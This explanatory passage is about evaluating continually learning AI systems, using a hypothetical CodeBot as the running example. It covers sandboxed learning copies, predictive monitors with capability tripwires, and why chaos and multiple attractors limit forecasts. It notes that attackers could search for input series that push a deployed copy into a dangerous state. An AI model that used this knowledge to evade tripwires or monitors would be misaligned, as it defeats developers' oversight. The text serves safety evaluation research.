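A model's internals might change before its performance visibly improves. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports an internal signal related to the content of two-step questions in a model that still answered only 2.5% of new ones correctly. The paper presents this as a single local observation and makes no claim about when the ability formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes research on how abilities develop during training, including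 whether they appear in sudden stages. So far, this work gives developers reasons to investigate an update, but no measurement to compare with a danger threshold.

### Sandboxes and forecasts for systems that learn

All these methods examine a system after it has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the paths a learning system could take, before and during its use, and propose two tools for doing so.

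Evaluators can place copies of the system in a sandbox, where the copies learn from long, controlled series of interactions. The evaluators can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the copies' answers, or let the copies choose what to do next. At intervals, they switch off learning and measure the copies' capabilities and propensities.

CodeBot's developer could run 200 copies through six simulated months, some with beginners and others with security researchers. If none of the copies reached the tripwire, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar histories lead to it. That would be reassuring if all users shared one model, but if a million users each had their own learning copy, as many as 15,000 of those copies could still be dangerous.

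The sandbox runs also provide data for a predictive monitor. Each run records a copy's starting state, the inputs it then received and how its abilities changed. A model trained on these records could forecast whether a real copy is heading for the tripwire, and with what certainty. It could also flag a series of inputs that looks like deliberate manipulation. The developer could then intervene before the capability appears, which canary tests don't allow.

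This plan could fail because forecasts work only if similar systems with similar experiences develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system they don't. Small differences grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. If the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubled every week, a gap of 0.1 points, too small for any test to measure, would become 25.6 points after eight weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about three weeks.

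The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into harmless behaviour because they all started in the region that leads there. A rare series of experiences could push a deployed copy into a different region, and it might stay there long after those experiences ended. Attackers could search for such a series.

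Experiments can reveal both obstacles, but no number of uneventful runs can rule either out. Two nearly identical copies that drift far apart are enough to demonstrate chaos, and one copy that ends up somewhere new proves that another attractor exists. Nobody knows how serious these problems are in practice, but Pacchiardi and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect them in language models. They recommend starting with today's systems, which already learn within a conversation and through stored memory, and designing future ones to be predictable.

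They also answer several alternative views:

- **Chaos and multiple end states may be unavoidable in general-purpose systems.** They reply that only experiments can settle this, and that their proposal would provide them.
- **Users already build agents that nobody could test in advance.** They agree, and regard the study of learning paths as part of the solution.
- **Output filters are enough.** Filters will still stop clearly harmful answers, but they may miss a new capability or catch it too late.
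- **Developers already explore possible behaviour through fine-tuning and red-teaming.** The aim is similar, but existing practice ignores information about how people will actually use the system.
- **Evaluators could test after every learning step, as they do for systems that learn a series of well-defined tasks.** A general-purpose system that learns separately for each user has too many copies and too many possible tasks.

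Kanan, Mundt and colleagues support the last reply in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, their report on a 2025 research seminar. They say full evaluation takes too much computation for a model that adapts repeatedly, although their concern is lost abilities. The reply about fine-tuning and red-teaming is less convincing for a system like Composer, whose developer can test each updated model directly because every user gets the same one. The sandbox therefore matters more for systems that learn separately for each user.

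A post from August 2026, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes a practical problem with testing in any sandbox. A system in use may accumulate months of memories in which one event led to another. Evaluators could generate an artificial memory of the same size, but reproducing those chains of cause and effect would be much harder, and there is no time to build up a real equivalent before release. They could instead test the system repeatedly during use, which is expensive, or test it without realistic memories and hope that the results also hold in use. The post expresses cautious optimism about the second option if the memories are stored as text and can change the system only within limits.

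CodeBot's developer has no real memories to copy until people have used the product for some months. If copies of CodeBot share a memory, a skill that one picks up can also reach all the others before the next test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate to the period over which forecasts are reliable. If the sandbox tests have covered three months, for example, CodeBot's memories could expire after three months. Users would lose some of what they had taught it, and the developer could extend the limit as it completed longer tests.
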